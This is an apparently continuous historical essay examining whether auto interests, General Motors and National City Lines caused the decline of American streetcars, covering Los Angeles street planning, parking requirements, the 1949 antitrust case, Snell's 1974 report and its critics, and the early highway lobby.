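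Snethen wrote in 1926 that the Traffic Commission considered public transportation vital, and that a hundred prominent citizens had joined its rapid transit committee. By the end of 1928 the committee reported that it had not had a chance to meet regularly, while more than 100 street projects were under way. That year, according to Spitzzeri, the commission opposed a complete ban on downtown parking. There is little sign that the commission's car interests campaigned against rail, and they did not need to. They put their effort into streets, and nobody with comparable money and staff promoted trains.

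### The Auto Club's motorways of 1937

Ernest East joined the Auto Club in 1921 as its first staff engineer. In 1937 the club published his plan for a regional network of motorways. These roads would be reserved for motor vehicles, with no street-level crossings and no shops or driveways along the edge. In business districts they would run on elevated structures and pass through buildings that also held parking.

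The club could not build any of this itself. Roth credits the first freeways mostly to the city's engineers, who negotiated with landowners, railways and other agencies for each stretch and paid for key links with New Deal public works money. Street-railway companies cooperated too. The early plans assumed that transit would keep its existing riders, because the freeways could not work if everyone drove.

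By then most people who rode into the central district came by car (385,000 of 630,000 in a 12-hour count in the late 1930s). The Auto Club gave the engineers a plan and political support, but here too there is little evidence that carmakers directed its work. State fuel taxes, and after 1956 federal money, paid for most of the network that followed.

### Did residents choose cars because they distrusted the streetcar companies?

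In *Los Angeles and the Automobile* (1987), the historian Scott Bottles argued that residents welcomed the car as a democratic alternative to the streetcar. In his account, they blamed the streetcar companies for crowding and poor service and saw little hope of controlling them. Reformers had won the 1909 city elections by attacking the railroads. When the city tried to favor streetcars by banning parking in 1920, the public rejected the ban, and in 1924 it voted for street improvements. *No, Everyone, there was No Los Angeles Streetcar Conspiracy*, a combative blog post by Bunker Hill Los Angeles, gives a popular version of this argument and also blames the fixed fare and paving duties for the streetcars' decline.

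The companies gave people some reason to distrust them. In 1919, when Pacific Electric's franchise on Sunset Boulevard came up for renewal, the utilities board invited bids. Any rival would have had to buy the existing tracks, so only Pacific Electric bid, offering $100.

Crowding was also a real problem. According to the 1924 street plan, streetcars carried 517,580 passengers a day in the first week of December 1918 and 1,065,000 in the same week of 1923, while the number of cars in service rose only from 750 to 964. Daily passengers per car therefore rose 60 percent, from about 690 to about 1,105. The true increase was probably smaller, because the influenza epidemic had kept many people at home in late 1918. Ridership still roughly doubled between the two counts, which weakens the idea that distrust drove people away.

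Roth offers several replies to Bottles:

- Osborne, who wrote the parking ban, was also a principal architect of the street plan. He did not think he was choosing between cars and streetcars.
- The people who protested against the ban talked about getting to shops. They did not present the protest as a stand against the railways.
- Buying a car is not a vote to pay for roads. Property owners defeated the widening of Vermont Avenue, and the largest project in the 1924 plan, the rebuilding of Tenth Street, lost in court in 1926 and to protests in 1932.
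- Streetcar companies took part in planning the new roads, and the officials who made room for cars also tried to keep the streetcars running.

The first two replies are convincing about 1920. The third proves less than Roth suggests, because people often support road building in general but oppose a road that would take their own front yard. Voters approved the street plan and the 1926 tax, but they never got to choose on a ballot between a funded rail system and a funded street system, so their votes cannot show which they would have preferred. Roth accepts that Bottles helped discredit the story of a conspiracy against the city's streetcars, and much of what he describes happened long before National City Lines bought the Los Angeles Railway in 1945.

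Both accounts give auto interests a modest role in the outcome. Residents already wanted cars, which many found faster and more convenient than crowded streetcars. The Auto Club and the Traffic Commission had the most influence on what the city built in response, because they had plans ready when voters were willing to pay.

### Minimum parking requirements

Limits on curb parking meant that cars needed other places to park. In 1928 the Traffic Commission counted 146 parking lots and 58 garages downtown, with room for about 23,200 cars. Cities later made builders supply parking through minimum parking requirements. These rules, usually in the zoning code, require anyone putting up a building to provide a set number of off-street spaces, whether or not the people who use the building drive. The number usually depends on floor area or, for housing, on the number of apartments.

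Columbus, Ohio, adopted a parking requirement for apartment buildings in 1923. Los Angeles required parking at new apartment buildings in the 1930s and wrote broader requirements into its 1946 zoning code. In a 1946 survey of 76 cities, about one in six had such rules. Five years later about 70 percent had adopted them or were doing so.

A parking space in an open lot takes about 330 square feet, including its share of the driving lanes. For a one-story building with 10,000 square feet of floor, the table applies parking ratios that Los Angeles used for many years.

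| Use | Spaces required per 1,000 square feet | Spaces | Land for parking (square feet) | Parking as share of building and lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 2 | 20 | 6,600 | 40% |
| Shop | 4 | 40 | 13,200 | 57% |
| Restaurant | 10 | 100 | 33,000 | 77% |

A shop owner therefore had to buy more land for cars than for the shop. A parking garage used less land but cost much more per space. Either way the cost went into rents and prices, so customers who came by bus helped pay for other people's parking. The lots also pushed buildings farther apart, which made walking and transit less practical.

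Planners and traffic engineers promoted parking requirements as a way to relieve crowded curbs. Merchants wanted room for customers, and homeowners wanted to keep strangers' cars off their streets. Carmakers benefited from the added parking, but there is little direct evidence that they asked for the requirements.

Some builders would have provided parking anyway. Department stores on Wilshire Boulevard, beginning with Bullock's in 1929, put lots behind their buildings and made the entrance from the lot grander than the one on the street. The rules may have changed little for stores like these, but they mattered more for small shops, apartments near streetcar lines and other buildings whose owners would have chosen fewer spaces. In 2022 California barred its cities from imposing most parking requirements within half a mile of a major transit stop.

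## National City Lines and the General Motors antitrust case

Auto interests in Los Angeles mostly left the transit companies alone. General Motors (GM) made buses as well as cars, and in the 1930s it began investing in transit companies in other cities. Its best-known investment was in National City Lines, a holding company that bought local transit systems and ran buses. In 1949 a federal jury convicted GM, National City Lines and several oil, tire and truck firms of conspiring to monopolize the sale of supplies. The government never charged anyone with destroying the streetcar, though many people remember the convictions as being for that.

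### GM's first bus conversions

GM sold buses through Yellow Truck & Coach, a manufacturer it had controlled since the mid-1920s. According to Guilbault's *Sorry Van*, a defense of the conspiracy account on a streetcar history website, Yellow lost money in seven of its first ten years under GM, including $6.8 million in 1927.

Yellow's managers saw a possible market in small cities, where many streetcar companies were losing money and running worn-out cars. But the power companies that owned those streetcars generally would not switch to buses. According to court records quoted in Bianco (1998), *Kennedy, 60 Minutes, and Roger Rabbit*, Yellow decided that it would have to pay for the first conversions itself, and in 1932 it set up a holding company, United Cities Motor Transit, with $300,000. United Cities invested in transit firms in Kalamazoo and Saginaw, Michigan, and in Springfield, Ohio,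 and replaced their streetcars with buses. It then handed the firms to other managers and sold its stake. A similar plan for Portland, Oregon, failed. The American Transit Association, the industry's trade body, censured the holding company, which closed in 1935.

GM set out to replace streetcars several years before it bought stock in National City Lines. By its own account, it wanted to sell buses, and it began with small systems that were already in trouble.

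### How National City Lines paid for its growth

Roy Fitzgerald and his brother started a bus business in Minnesota in 1920 with two second-hand vehicles. In 1936 they organized National City Lines as a holding company, and manufacturers and suppliers at first lent it money. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, described what followed in its 1951 ruling in the criminal case, *United States v. National City Lines*. It found that National decided in 1938 to buy transit systems in cities where streetcars "were no longer practicable" and to run buses instead. National had little capital, and its earlier experience of selling stock to the public had been discouraging, so it sought money from the companies whose products it already used.

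GM and the tire maker Firestone sold throughout the country. Phillips Petroleum sold fuel in the Midwest, and Standard Oil of California sold it on the Pacific coast, where National's affiliate Pacific City Lines was buying systems. These four companies and Mack, which made trucks and buses, together paid more than $9 million for preferred stock, which usually pays a fixed dividend and carries few or no voting rights.

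The suppliers knowingly paid too much. In April 1939 National told Phillips that it was paying $50 a share for stock that sold for about $40 in thin trading. A Phillips executive wrote to Firestone that July that GM and Mack were each putting in $500,000 on the same basis. If they paid the same price, each received

$500,000 ÷ $50 = 10,000 shares, worth about 10,000 × $40 = $400,000

The other $100,000 was in effect the price of a supply contract. Each supplier signed its own contract, which ran for ten years. In these contracts National and its local companies promised:

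- to buy all their buses, tires and fuel from the suppliers that had invested
- to end existing contracts with competing suppliers as early as they could
- to sign no new contracts with competitors for those products
- not to change their type of equipment, or buy new equipment that used any fuel or means of propulsion "other than gas."

The ban on new electric equipment matters most to the argument about streetcars. A transit company that could not buy new streetcars would have to switch to buses when the old ones wore out, although the ban did not require National to scrap its existing equipment.

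The judges thought the jury could reasonably infer that National had proposed the financing and that the suppliers had asked for exclusive contracts in return. This fits poorly with Guilbault's claim that GM created National. Bianco, who rejects the conspiracy account, also calls National a GM subsidiary, but the court described GM as one of several suppliers that had bought National's stock.

In April 1939 National owned or controlled 29 local companies in 27 cities and ten states. By April 1947 National and its affiliates had 46 systems in 45 cities and 16 states. The suppliers sold them more than $37 million worth of goods between 1937 and May 1947, roughly four dollars for every dollar the suppliers had put into the stock. More than $11 million of those sales came in 1946.

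### The two charges of 1947

In 1946, Edwin Quinby, the founder of a group that campaigned for electric railways, published a 24-page warning about National's owners. He told mayors, transit engineers, taxpayers and riders of a "deliberately planned campaign to swindle you" out of their electric railways. Federal officials had already looked into some of National's finances in 1941, so Quinby may have hurried the prosecution but was probably not its only cause.

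In April 1947 a federal grand jury in California indicted nine corporations and seven of their executives under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. The case moved to Chicago, where a jury decided it in 1949. There were two charges:

- **Control of transit companies.** Prosecutors said the defendants had conspired to gain control of a substantial number of local transit companies and to keep competitors from selling buses, fuel and tires to them. The jury acquitted.
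- **Monopoly of supplies.** Prosecutors said the defendants had conspired to monopolize the sale of those products to the transit companies in National's group. The jury convicted.

On appeal, the companies argued that the verdicts contradicted each other because the government had used the same evidence for both charges. Judge Lindley, writing for the appeals court, disagreed. The control charge alleged both a plan to take over transit companies and a plan to shut out rival suppliers, so jurors who doubted the takeover plan could reject the whole charge and still believe that the suppliers had conspired to monopolize sales. Lindley added that the conviction would have stood even if the verdicts had been inconsistent, because the law does not require a jury to be consistent across counts.

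The companies also argued that a single customer's business was not a market that anyone could monopolize. The appeals court relied on a Supreme Court case about the purchase of some 5,000 taxicabs in four cities, which the justices had considered a large enough share of trade to protect. Supplies for transit in 45 cities were plainly enough by that standard. The trial judge had refused to hear much of the evidence that suppliers often financed their customers and that National bought only a tiny share of the country's fuel and tires. The appeals court agreed that neither point was a defense.

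The government used letters to prove that the suppliers had acted together. National had sent copies of its negotiations with one supplier to others, and the suppliers had written to each other about the terms. A Firestone executive told Phillips that he had been "hob-nobbing" in New York with Fitzgerald and others interested in "our proposition," and that everyone would probably benefit.

The evidence for a joint supply scheme was strong, although the trial judge said he might not have convicted in a trial without a jury. Neither verdict settles what the companies intended for streetcars. Guy Span, a critic of the conspiracy account, wrote in *Paving the Way for Buses* (2003) that the government had acquitted the companies of an illegal conspiracy to destroy streetcars. He reads too much into the acquittal. Prosecutors had to prove a conspiracy to control transit companies, and replacing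 a streetcar with a bus was legal.

The court fined GM $5,000, then the maximum under the Sherman Act, and its treasurer one dollar. According to Guilbault, the other companies and executives received the same fines, and the prosecutor William Dixon was "shocked and disgusted." The appeals court upheld the convictions in January 1951.

### The civil suit and the later case about GM's buses

The government had filed a civil suit alongside the criminal case to stop the arrangements. National and Pacific City Lines settled it in December 1954 without admitting any violation. The *Final Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois barred National from buying equipment on the condition that the supplier also buy National's stock. It also barred National from signing supply contracts that limited where it operated, what vehicles it bought or whether it converted from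 one type to another, and required competitive bidding for new fuel and tire contracts. The order would have ruled out another "other than gas" clause, but by then many of National's cities had already lost their streetcars.

The suppliers went to trial without a jury in January 1955, and nearly all of them won. In his *Final Judgment and Decree* (1955), Judge Julius Hoffman canceled three fuel contracts that Standard Oil of California held with Pacific City Lines and with the transit companies in Salt Lake City and Los Angeles. All three were due to expire within six months. He denied everything else the government had asked for, so the suit changed nothing for GM.

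A separate federal case concerned GM's bus manufacturing. GM came to dominate the market as competitors left, and the Justice Department accused it of monopolizing the business. GM settled in 1965 by agreeing to a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a final ruling on guilt. Guilbault writes that the conditions included licensing its technology to others. The decree did not quickly restore competition, since GM still made most of the country's city buses in 1973. GM left the business in 1987, after transit agencies had begun to ask for more innovative buses and rivals had offered them.

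Bianco describes the bus case as essentially a return to the antitrust cases of the 1940s. However, it was mainly about whether any city could find a serious alternative to GM's buses, whereas the 1947 charges concerned what one group of transit companies could buy.

### Bradford Snell's report and GM's reply

The conviction attracted much more attention in the 1970s than it had in 1949. Bradford Snell, an antitrust lawyer, studied the car industry with a grant from the Stern Fund, a New York foundation. His report, *American Ground Transport* (1974), blamed the economic power of the big carmakers for much of what was wrong with American transportation. He then joined the staff of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, which was considering a bill to break up concentrated industries.

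Testifying in February 1974, during a severe oil shortage, Snell (1974) proposed splitting GM, Ford and Chrysler into smaller companies. He argued that GM had a conflict of interest because it made cars, trucks, buses and locomotives. He calculated that one bus could replace 35 cars, so GM's revenue was ten times greater if it sold the cars. He said that GM had therefore replaced more than 100 electric rail and electric bus systems in 45 cities with its own buses, and had used the "other than gas" contracts to stop cities from going back. In his account, riders disliked the buses and bought cars.

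Snell said this was an inevitable result of monopoly, not the work of "malevolent or rapacious GM executives." His proposal depended on this point, since replacing GM's managers would not have removed the incentive.

Snell's account of that incentive has a weakness. GM would gain from bad bus service only if enough passengers left and bought GM cars. But as an investor in National and its exclusive bus supplier, GM also lost money when passengers left, because a shrinking transit company buys fewer buses. That loss would have been small compared with GM's income from cars, so the objection does not prove Snell wrong. It does mean that the supply contracts, the best documentary evidence in the case, are easier to explain as a way to sell buses than as a way to sell cars.

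Snell's number of cities is also too high if it means cities where National removed the streetcars. Chicago Railfan's *National City Lines*, a hobbyist's list, has 55 entries for places where National or Pacific City Lines once owned the transit company, and marks 21 of them as conversions from streetcars. This count may be too low, because Joliet, Illinois, is not marked, although Guilbault quotes Fitzgerald as saying that the streetcars there stopped one night and his buses started the next day. Snell's figure also includes systems outside National's group, such as New York's, and some that had almost disappeared before National arrived, such as Salt Lake City's, which had one streetcar line left when National bought the company in 1944.

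GM replied that April with *The Truth About "American Ground Transport"* (1974). Snell had also accused the company of helping to arm Nazi Germany, and GM addressed that charge first, in a section headed "General Motors Did Not Assist the Nazis," according to the History News Network. GM also argued that the public had wanted buses, quoting a New York civic leader who said in 1930 that nearly every civic organization in Manhattan had been seeking them for years. It would not discuss some of Snell's allegations because they were before the courts.

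The subcommittee printed Snell's report and the reply to it together in an appendix to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Industrial Reorganization Act* (1974). The Senate binding made the report look like the committee's own finding, and the chairman later apologized for this.

### Cliff Slater, Robert Post and other critics

Some experts objected immediately. George Hilton, a UCLA economist whose history of electric railways Snell had cited, told the subcommittee that parts of the report were too simplistic to take seriously. He argued that changes on this scale came from public preferences, new technology and other impersonal causes, and that no monopolist could have engineered them.

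Cliff Slater made the most detailed rebuttal in 1997. He accepted the supply conviction and agreed that GM had wanted to replace streetcars with buses, but argued that buses would have won without the company's help.

Snell had called New York's 1936 conversion the industry's turning point and attributed it to GM and the Omnibus Corporation, a bus company with close ties to GM. Slater traced what happened to each of 43 transit routes.

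| Routes in New York | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Third Avenue system | 7 | Stayed streetcars until 1948 |
| Second Avenue company | 4 | Failed in 1933; another firm ran buses |
| Dry Dock company | 2 | Failed in 1932; another firm ran buses |
| Fifth Avenue routes | 10 | Never had streetcars |
| Green Bus Lines | 6 | Always buses or jitneys |
| Harlem and Eighth and Ninth Avenue lines | 4 | Closed before Omnibus started buses |
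| New York Railways | 10 | Omnibus converted them in 1936 |

By this count, the GM affiliate replaced streetcars on ten of the 43 routes, and ridership on those ten rose 62 percent in the first year. The count understates the conversion because it treats every route alike. Guilbault reports that Omnibus removed 92 miles of streetcar lines in Manhattan. A bus company in the same group had held a majority of the New York Railways stock since 1926, so the streetcar company was not independent when it sold the lines to a bus operator. Still, Snell was wrong to say that GM had converted the whole New York network in 18 months.

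Slater's wider argument depends on buses costing less than streetcars. A company in New Bedford, Massachusetts, reported in 1938 that moving a seat one mile cost nearly 20 percent less by bus than by streetcar. In 1949 San Francisco, which ran its own lines, put operating costs at $4.50 an hour for a bus and $7.11 for a streetcar. Slater considered the biggest difference to be the cost of tracks and overhead wires, along with the paving that many franchises required of streetcar companies. Neither comparison includes these costs.

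The San Francisco figures also leave out how many people each vehicle carried. To match the bus's cost per passenger, a streetcar there had to carry

$7.11 ÷ $4.50 ≈ 1.6

times as many riders an hour. A large streetcar on a crowded line might have done so, but one on a quiet line almost certainly could not. Slater claimed that by 1950 the bus was cheaper even on the busiest routes, and the hourly figures alone do not prove that.

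He also pointed to places where GM had little or no influence. Honolulu bought buses from Twin Coach, a competitor, in 1933 and had replaced all its streetcars by 1941. British operators abandoned 18 street railways by 1930 and another 39 by the end of the decade. These examples are good evidence that many streetcar lines would have closed anyway, but weaker evidence of how quickly each American city would have closed them or whether it would have kept a few of the best.

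The historian Robert Post took a similar view in *The Streetcar Conspiracy*, a 1998 reply in American Heritage magazine to a reader's letter. He wrote that no court had convicted National of conspiring to destroy street railways, an industry he called "already adept at self-destruction." He also doubted the motives behind newer rail projects, which he thought took money from buses that poorer people used.

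Bianco tried to explain why the story persists despite criticism, using an idea from the political scientist Deborah Stone. Stone describes a kind of political story in which a few people secretly control a harm that everyone else thought was beyond control. Such a story always ends with a call to take back control. In 1974 senators were asking why the public had so few alternatives to cars during an oil crisis, and Snell's account gave them a culprit and a remedy. In Bianco's view the real cause was a failure of public policy and a conflict among the groups trying to shape it. Her explanation may account for the story's popularity, but it is not evidence for or against the story itself.

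### Those who defend the conspiracy account

Some academics accepted the central charge. The economist David St. Clair argued in 1981 and 1986 that the conspiracy claim makes sense only if buses were worse than the vehicles they replaced, and concluded that they were. Glenn Yago relied heavily on Snell in a 1984 comparison of German and American cities. A 1998 rebuttal to Slater, published in the same journal as his article, accepted that streetcars faced many difficulties but argued that they would not have nearly disappeared by 1968 without GM and its partners.

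Post was answering a letter from a transportation planner named Lietwiler, which American Heritage printed under the same title, *The Streetcar Conspiracy*. Lietwiler wrote that the Justice Department officials on the case had told Snell they were certain that GM meant to destroy the street railways, and that this was not against the law. This is secondhand testimony, and the officials had been on the prosecution's side. But Lietwiler was right about the law, which explains how the companies could have had such a plan without being charged for it.

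Lietwiler's best evidence was Washington, D.C. Streetcars there ran on 18 percent of the route mileage, carried 50.5 percent of the passengers and made a profit, while the buses lost money. If the buses carried the rest, each mile of streetcar route had about

(50.5 ÷ 18) ÷ (49.5 ÷ 82) ≈ 4.6

times as many passengers as each mile of bus route. The streetcars were on the city's busiest streets, where almost any vehicle would have earned more, so their profit does not show that they were cheaper to run than buses would have been on the same streets. But Lietwiler added that losses grew and fares rose as soon as buses took over the remaining lines. That is at least some evidence that a few heavily used streetcar lines were worth keeping. Post replied that the streetcars were also a quarter slower than the buses, which passengers would hardly have considered an advantage.

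Guilbault's article reports that the streetcar companies in Butte, Montana, and Beaumont, Texas, had invested substantially in their lines less than five years before National took over. If so, National was not just replacing systems that had already failed. He also lists conflicts of interest in other cities. The chairman of San Francisco's Public Utilities Commission, who strongly favored buses, was a Cadillac dealer. Marmion Mills, a former GM engineer, oversaw the conversion in Seattle. These links make San Francisco a less independent example than Slater supposed, though they do not show that a different chairman or engineer would have decided differently.

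By his own account, GM was not involved in his most dramatic case, Minneapolis and St. Paul. The Twin Cities had a large, well-kept streetcar system with many modern cars. New owners scrapped it in the 1950s. In 1960 a jury convicted two of the men responsible, the lawyer Fred Ossanna and a former National manager, of fraud. The episode shows that a dishonest owner could destroy a healthy system, and that GM could profit from selling the replacement buses without having planned the destruction.

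Even Span, who thought Snell paranoid, accepted that GM had waged a war on electric transit. He denied only that this was the sole reason electric transit declined. Most of the serious disagreement is therefore about how much difference GM's efforts made. Three cities where National had a large stake provide some evidence.

### Los Angeles, Oakland and St. Louis

Los Angeles was Snell's main example, and his account of it was badly wrong. He said GM and its allies bought the local transit companies in the late 1930s and tore up the world's largest electric railway network. That network, Pacific Electric's red cars, belonged to the Southern Pacific Railroad until 1953, when it sold the passenger service to the bus company Metropolitan Coach Lines. A public authority later took over and closed the last red car line, to Long Beach, in 1961. Sy Adler, a scholar of the city's transit, wrote that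 everything in Snell's account of Los Angeles transit was wrong.

Adler's verdict is slightly overstated. Pacific City Lines took over Pacific Electric's local operations in Glendale and Pasadena in 1940 and replaced the streetcars with buses. J. L. Haugh, who was involved in Metropolitan's purchase of the red cars, had been president of a transit company that National controlled in Oakland. However, this was a connection between managers, and Slater found no GM affiliate that ever owned Pacific Electric itself.

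The yellow cars of the Los Angeles Railway did come under National's control, in 1945. According to Bunker Hill Los Angeles, the company had begun converting lines to buses in 1930. Together with Pacific Electric, it was carrying 29 million bus passengers a year by then. Soon after taking control, National announced that it would scrap all but three of the yellow car lines, and it replaced many of them over the next few years. The same public authority took over the remaining lines in 1958 and ended streetcar service in 1963. National very likely hastened the end of many yellow car lines, but the public owner decided that the rest were not worth keeping.

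Oakland fits the conspiracy account better. The Key System ran streetcars there and electric trains across the bay to San Francisco. National's group tried to take it over in 1939 and 1940, but Key System insiders blocked the attempts. The group gained control in 1946 and had closed every remaining local streetcar line by the end of 1948. Joseph Alioto, the mayor of San Francisco, told the Senate in 1974 that if the Key System had survived, the region would not have needed to build a new rail tunnel under the bay.

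Slater answered that engineers recommended the tunnel in January 1956, while the Key System's trains were still running. This is a good reply to Alioto, since planners wanted something better even before the old trains had gone, but it does not explain why the streetcars disappeared so quickly after 1946. National kept the trains across the bridge until 1958, which suggests that it was willing to run electric service where many people were going the same way. It is unknown whether another owner would have kept any of Oakland's street lines, but the timing makes National's influence more plausible there than in places where conversion was already well under way.

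In St. Louis, National had a large stake in the transit company from 1940 to 1963, and streetcars ran for most of that time. They outlasted Chicago's streetcars, which National never controlled. National probably would not have kept them so long if it had wanted to remove every streetcar as fast as possible. The system did shrink, and a consultant, W. C. Gilman, later recommended closing the last four lines. Guilbault points out that Gilman was also an officer of two oil companies.

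A note in Bianco's study of Portland, *The Decline of Transit* (1997), confirms that National ran both streetcars and buses in St. Louis and Los Angeles. This suggests that National did not apply the "other than gas" clause strictly everywhere, since doing so should have moved its companies steadily toward buses alone. One reason may be that National had less power in these two cities. The 1954 settlement dealt with their supply contracts separately and required National only to do what it could to end them. In smaller cities, where National owned the whole company and the streetcar lines were weak, it had both the power and a financial reason to switch completely to buses.

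## The highway lobby and the Interstate system

General Motors also tried to influence how governments taxed drivers and spent the revenue. In 1932, the year GM set up its first company to replace streetcars, GM president Alfred Sloan led the founding of the National Highway Users Conference. This coalition of carmakers, truckers, oil companies and auto clubs campaigned for decades to reserve gasoline taxes for roads.

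### A gasoline tax only for roads

Oregon began taxing gasoline in 1919, at one cent a gallon. By 1929 every state had a gasoline tax, and together they collected $431 million that year. The new revenue eased the tax burden on landowners. W. C. Markham, who directed the state highway officials' association for two decades, recalled that property taxes had paid for 51.8 percent of road construction in about 1922 and gasoline taxes for 9.5 percent, according to a history published by the U.S. Department of Transportation.

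During the Depression, states short of money spent part of this revenue on schools and relief. In 1932 Congress added a federal gasoline tax to reduce the deficit, according to another U.S. Department of Transportation history. The rate started at one cent a gallon and reached two cents by the early 1950s.

The conference objected to both practices. The historian Mark Rose, in *PAR- Project Adequate Roads*, describes the conference's theory that each group of road users should pay for roads in proportion to its use of them. Members saw a gasoline tax as a charge for using the highway, so they considered it unfair to spend the money on anything else, which they called diversion. They wanted the federal government to drop its gasoline tax and the states to ban diversion in their constitutions. Congress helped somewhat in 1934 with a law that could cost a state up to a third of its federal road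 aid if it increased its diversion. By the early 1950s a number of states had passed the reforms the conference wanted.

The theory has a reasonable claim to fairness, since drivers wore out the roads and landowners had once paid for them. But drivers on crowded city streets also slowed streetcars and endangered pedestrians, and road building compensated neither.

Reserving a tax for one purpose is called earmarking. An earmarked gasoline tax makes road spending grow with driving in five steps:

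1. The government charges a fixed number of cents on each gallon.
2. The law lets it spend the money only on roads.
3. Better roads make car trips quicker, so people drive more, and some move to places where they need a car.
4. More driving burns more gasoline, which brings in more tax at the same rate.
5. That money goes into more roads, without any vote to raise taxes.

Federal estimates from the 1950s show the size of the effect. Americans drove 557 billion vehicle miles in 1954, and planners expected 814 billion in 1965. If a vehicle averaged 12.5 miles to the gallon, a tax of three cents would raise

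557 billion ÷ 12.5 × $0.03 ≈ $1.34 billion in 1954

814 billion ÷ 12.5 × $0.03 ≈ $1.95 billion in 1965

Road funding would grow by 46 percent at an unchanged tax rate. A transit company's income, by contrast, fell when riders left, and no tax made up the difference.

The third step is the least certain, since driving was growing quickly with or without new roads. Inflation also weakens the cycle, because a fixed tax per gallon does not rise with construction costs. By January 1958 the expected federal cost of the Interstate system had risen from $27 billion to $34 billion, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Highway Policy Under President Eisenhower, 1957-1961*. Congress raised the tax to four cents in 1959.

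### GM's Futurama exhibit

At the 1939 New York World's Fair, GM showed the public what it hoped the new roads would look like. Its Futurama exhibit was a huge model of the United States as it might be in 1960. About 600 visitors at a time sat in moving armchairs and looked down on it for 15 minutes while a recorded voice described the scenery. The theater designer Norman Bel Geddes filled the model with half a million buildings, a million trees and 50,000 cars, 10,000 of them moving, according to Rejeski's *Who Needs Futurists When You Have The World's Fair*.

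Highways with as many as 14 lanes crossed the countryside, and electronically controlled cars traveled at set speeds of 50, 75 or 100 miles an hour. In the city, pedestrians used walkways above the traffic, which separated them from cars even further than the street rules of the 1920s had. Visitors left with a button that read "I Have Seen the Future."

GM had a commercial reason to build it. Two years earlier Miller McClintock, who headed the traffic bureau that carmakers funded at Harvard, had calculated that Americans would buy another 5 to 10 million cars if they had an efficient street system.

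More than five million people had taken the ride by the time the fair closed for the year, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *FHWA By Day*. A Gallup poll in May 1939 found it was the fair's most popular exhibit.

The exhibit's effect on policy is much harder to establish. In its modern account of the poll, Gallup goes furthest, claiming that the exhibit's popularity led President Franklin Roosevelt to ask Bel Geddes for advice, and that this culminated in the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1944. The dates do not fit that claim. Roosevelt gave a White House dinner for Bel Geddes on March 22, 1939, more than a month before the fair opened. On April 27, three days before the opening, he sent Congress a national highway plan that federal engineers had prepared.

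The dinner shows that GM's designer had access to the president, but the guests mainly discussed Roosevelt's favored idea of a federal agency that would buy wide strips of land along new roads and sell the surplus at a profit. The engineers were unimpressed by the exhibit, and Business Week reported that year that their bureau was inclined to "pooh-pooh the plan." Bel Geddes later turned his model into a proposal for a national network, which looked much like the Interstate map except that his highways avoided cities.

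Futurama may well have made people more willing to pay for such roads, as the Federal Highway Administration believes. But nobody measured visitors' opinions about highways before and after they saw it, and Congress did not pay for the system until 17 years later. Car ownership also grew far beyond the exhibit's forecast, which suggests that demand for roads did not depend on the exhibit. The narrator predicted about 38 million cars for 1960, but the actual number was 74.4 million, according to the Museum of the City of New York. By 1954 the country already had 48 million cars and hardly any Interstate highway.

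### The engineers' plans of 1939 and 1944

The federal plan began in 1938, when Congress told the Bureau of Public Roads, which distributed federal road aid, to study six toll highways across the country. Bureau chief Thomas MacDonald and his staff found from traffic surveys that tolls would not pay for most of the network, because few people drove long distances. Their report, *Toll Roads and Free Roads*, recommended toll-free highways instead, and Roosevelt sent it to Congress.

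The surveys showed that country roads were rarely too narrow for their traffic and that congestion was in and near cities. Most drivers approaching a large city wanted to go into it, so a bypass would not help them much. The report therefore called for highways through the middle of large cities, sunk below the streets or raised above them, and ranked these first among its projects. It also argued that downtown business districts were slowly decaying and that the new roads would give cities a reason to replan them. It said the routes could run through poor districts if cities acted before new buildings blocked the way.

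In 1941 Roosevelt appointed a committee to take the plan further. MacDonald chaired it, and its members included:

- the heads of highway work in Michigan and California
- Frederick Delano, who had led the city planning committee at Herbert Hoover's 1924 traffic conference
- Harland Bartholomew, a co-author of the 1924 Los Angeles street plan
- Rexford Tugwell, chairman of New York's planning commission

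None of them represented a carmaker. Their report, *Interregional Highways*, reached Congress in January 1944 and recommended about 39,000 miles of road.

The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1944 authorized a national highway system of up to 40,000 miles but set aside no money for it. In 1947 the federal roads bureau named the first 37,700 miles, about 2,900 of them in cities. Congress first voted money specifically for the system in 1952, and then only $25 million. In *Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956*, Richard Weingroff, a writer on the federal highway agency's staff, attributes the delay to disputes over how to divide the money among states and between city and country.

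The highway users could not settle these quarrels either. Late in 1951 the conference's leaders started Project Adequate Roads, a campaign to have engineers score each road for safety and capacity so that money would go to the worst ones first. The leaders also wanted to end the federal gasoline tax. According to Rose, state engineers left because they feared losing federal aid if the tax disappeared. Truckers were divided too, since small operators trusted their state governments while some larger ones wanted a single federal agency in charge.

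The campaign ended in late 1953, and its leaders accepted a federal gasoline tax as long as the money went to roads. State engineers, governors and members of Congress were already asking for this, and Congress had bills before it to create a trust fund. The lobby had defended earmarking for twenty years, but it followed others in applying it to the federal tax.

### The Clay committee

President Dwight Eisenhower had crossed the country with an army convoy in 1919, a trip of 62 days over terrible roads, and had seen Germany's highways during the war. In July 1954 he proposed spending $50 billion on roads over ten years, in addition to existing programs. The next month he asked Lucius Clay, a retired general, to lead a committee on how to pay for them. Clay ran the Continental Can Company and, as Weingroff, in *General Lucius D. Clay*, notes, sat on GM's board. He chose four other members:

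- Stephen Bechtel, the head of a large construction company
- Sloan Colt, the president of Bankers Trust
- William Roberts, the president of Allis-Chalmers, which made construction equipment
- Dave Beck, the president of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union

Clay said he wanted people who knew about building highways, but he turned down the New York road builder Robert Moses and anyone from the state highway officials' association because he thought they represented "special interests." He evidently did not apply that objection to an equipment maker, a truck drivers' union or a GM director.

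GM had other connections to the administration. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson had been its president. Francis du Pont, the commissioner of public roads, belonged to the family whose chemical company owned nearly a quarter of GM's stock.

Clay openly acknowledged the industry's stake in an interview with the highway users' magazine. He predicted 80 million vehicles within ten years and warned that without the roads "we may not have the 80 million vehicles," which he thought would be bad for the whole country. The railroads told the committee that better highways would move freight onto trucks. The committee replied in its report that other kinds of transportation were outside its task. The government thus planned its largest transport program without asking whether highways were the best use of the money.

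Clay proposed a federal corporation that would sell $25 billion in bonds and repay them from the existing gasoline tax over about 30 years. Car owners and truckers would get the roads without a higher tax rate. Harry Byrd, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, hated public debt and objected to some $11.5 billion in interest and to keeping the bonds out of the national debt. The Senate rejected the plan by 60 votes to 31 in May 1955.

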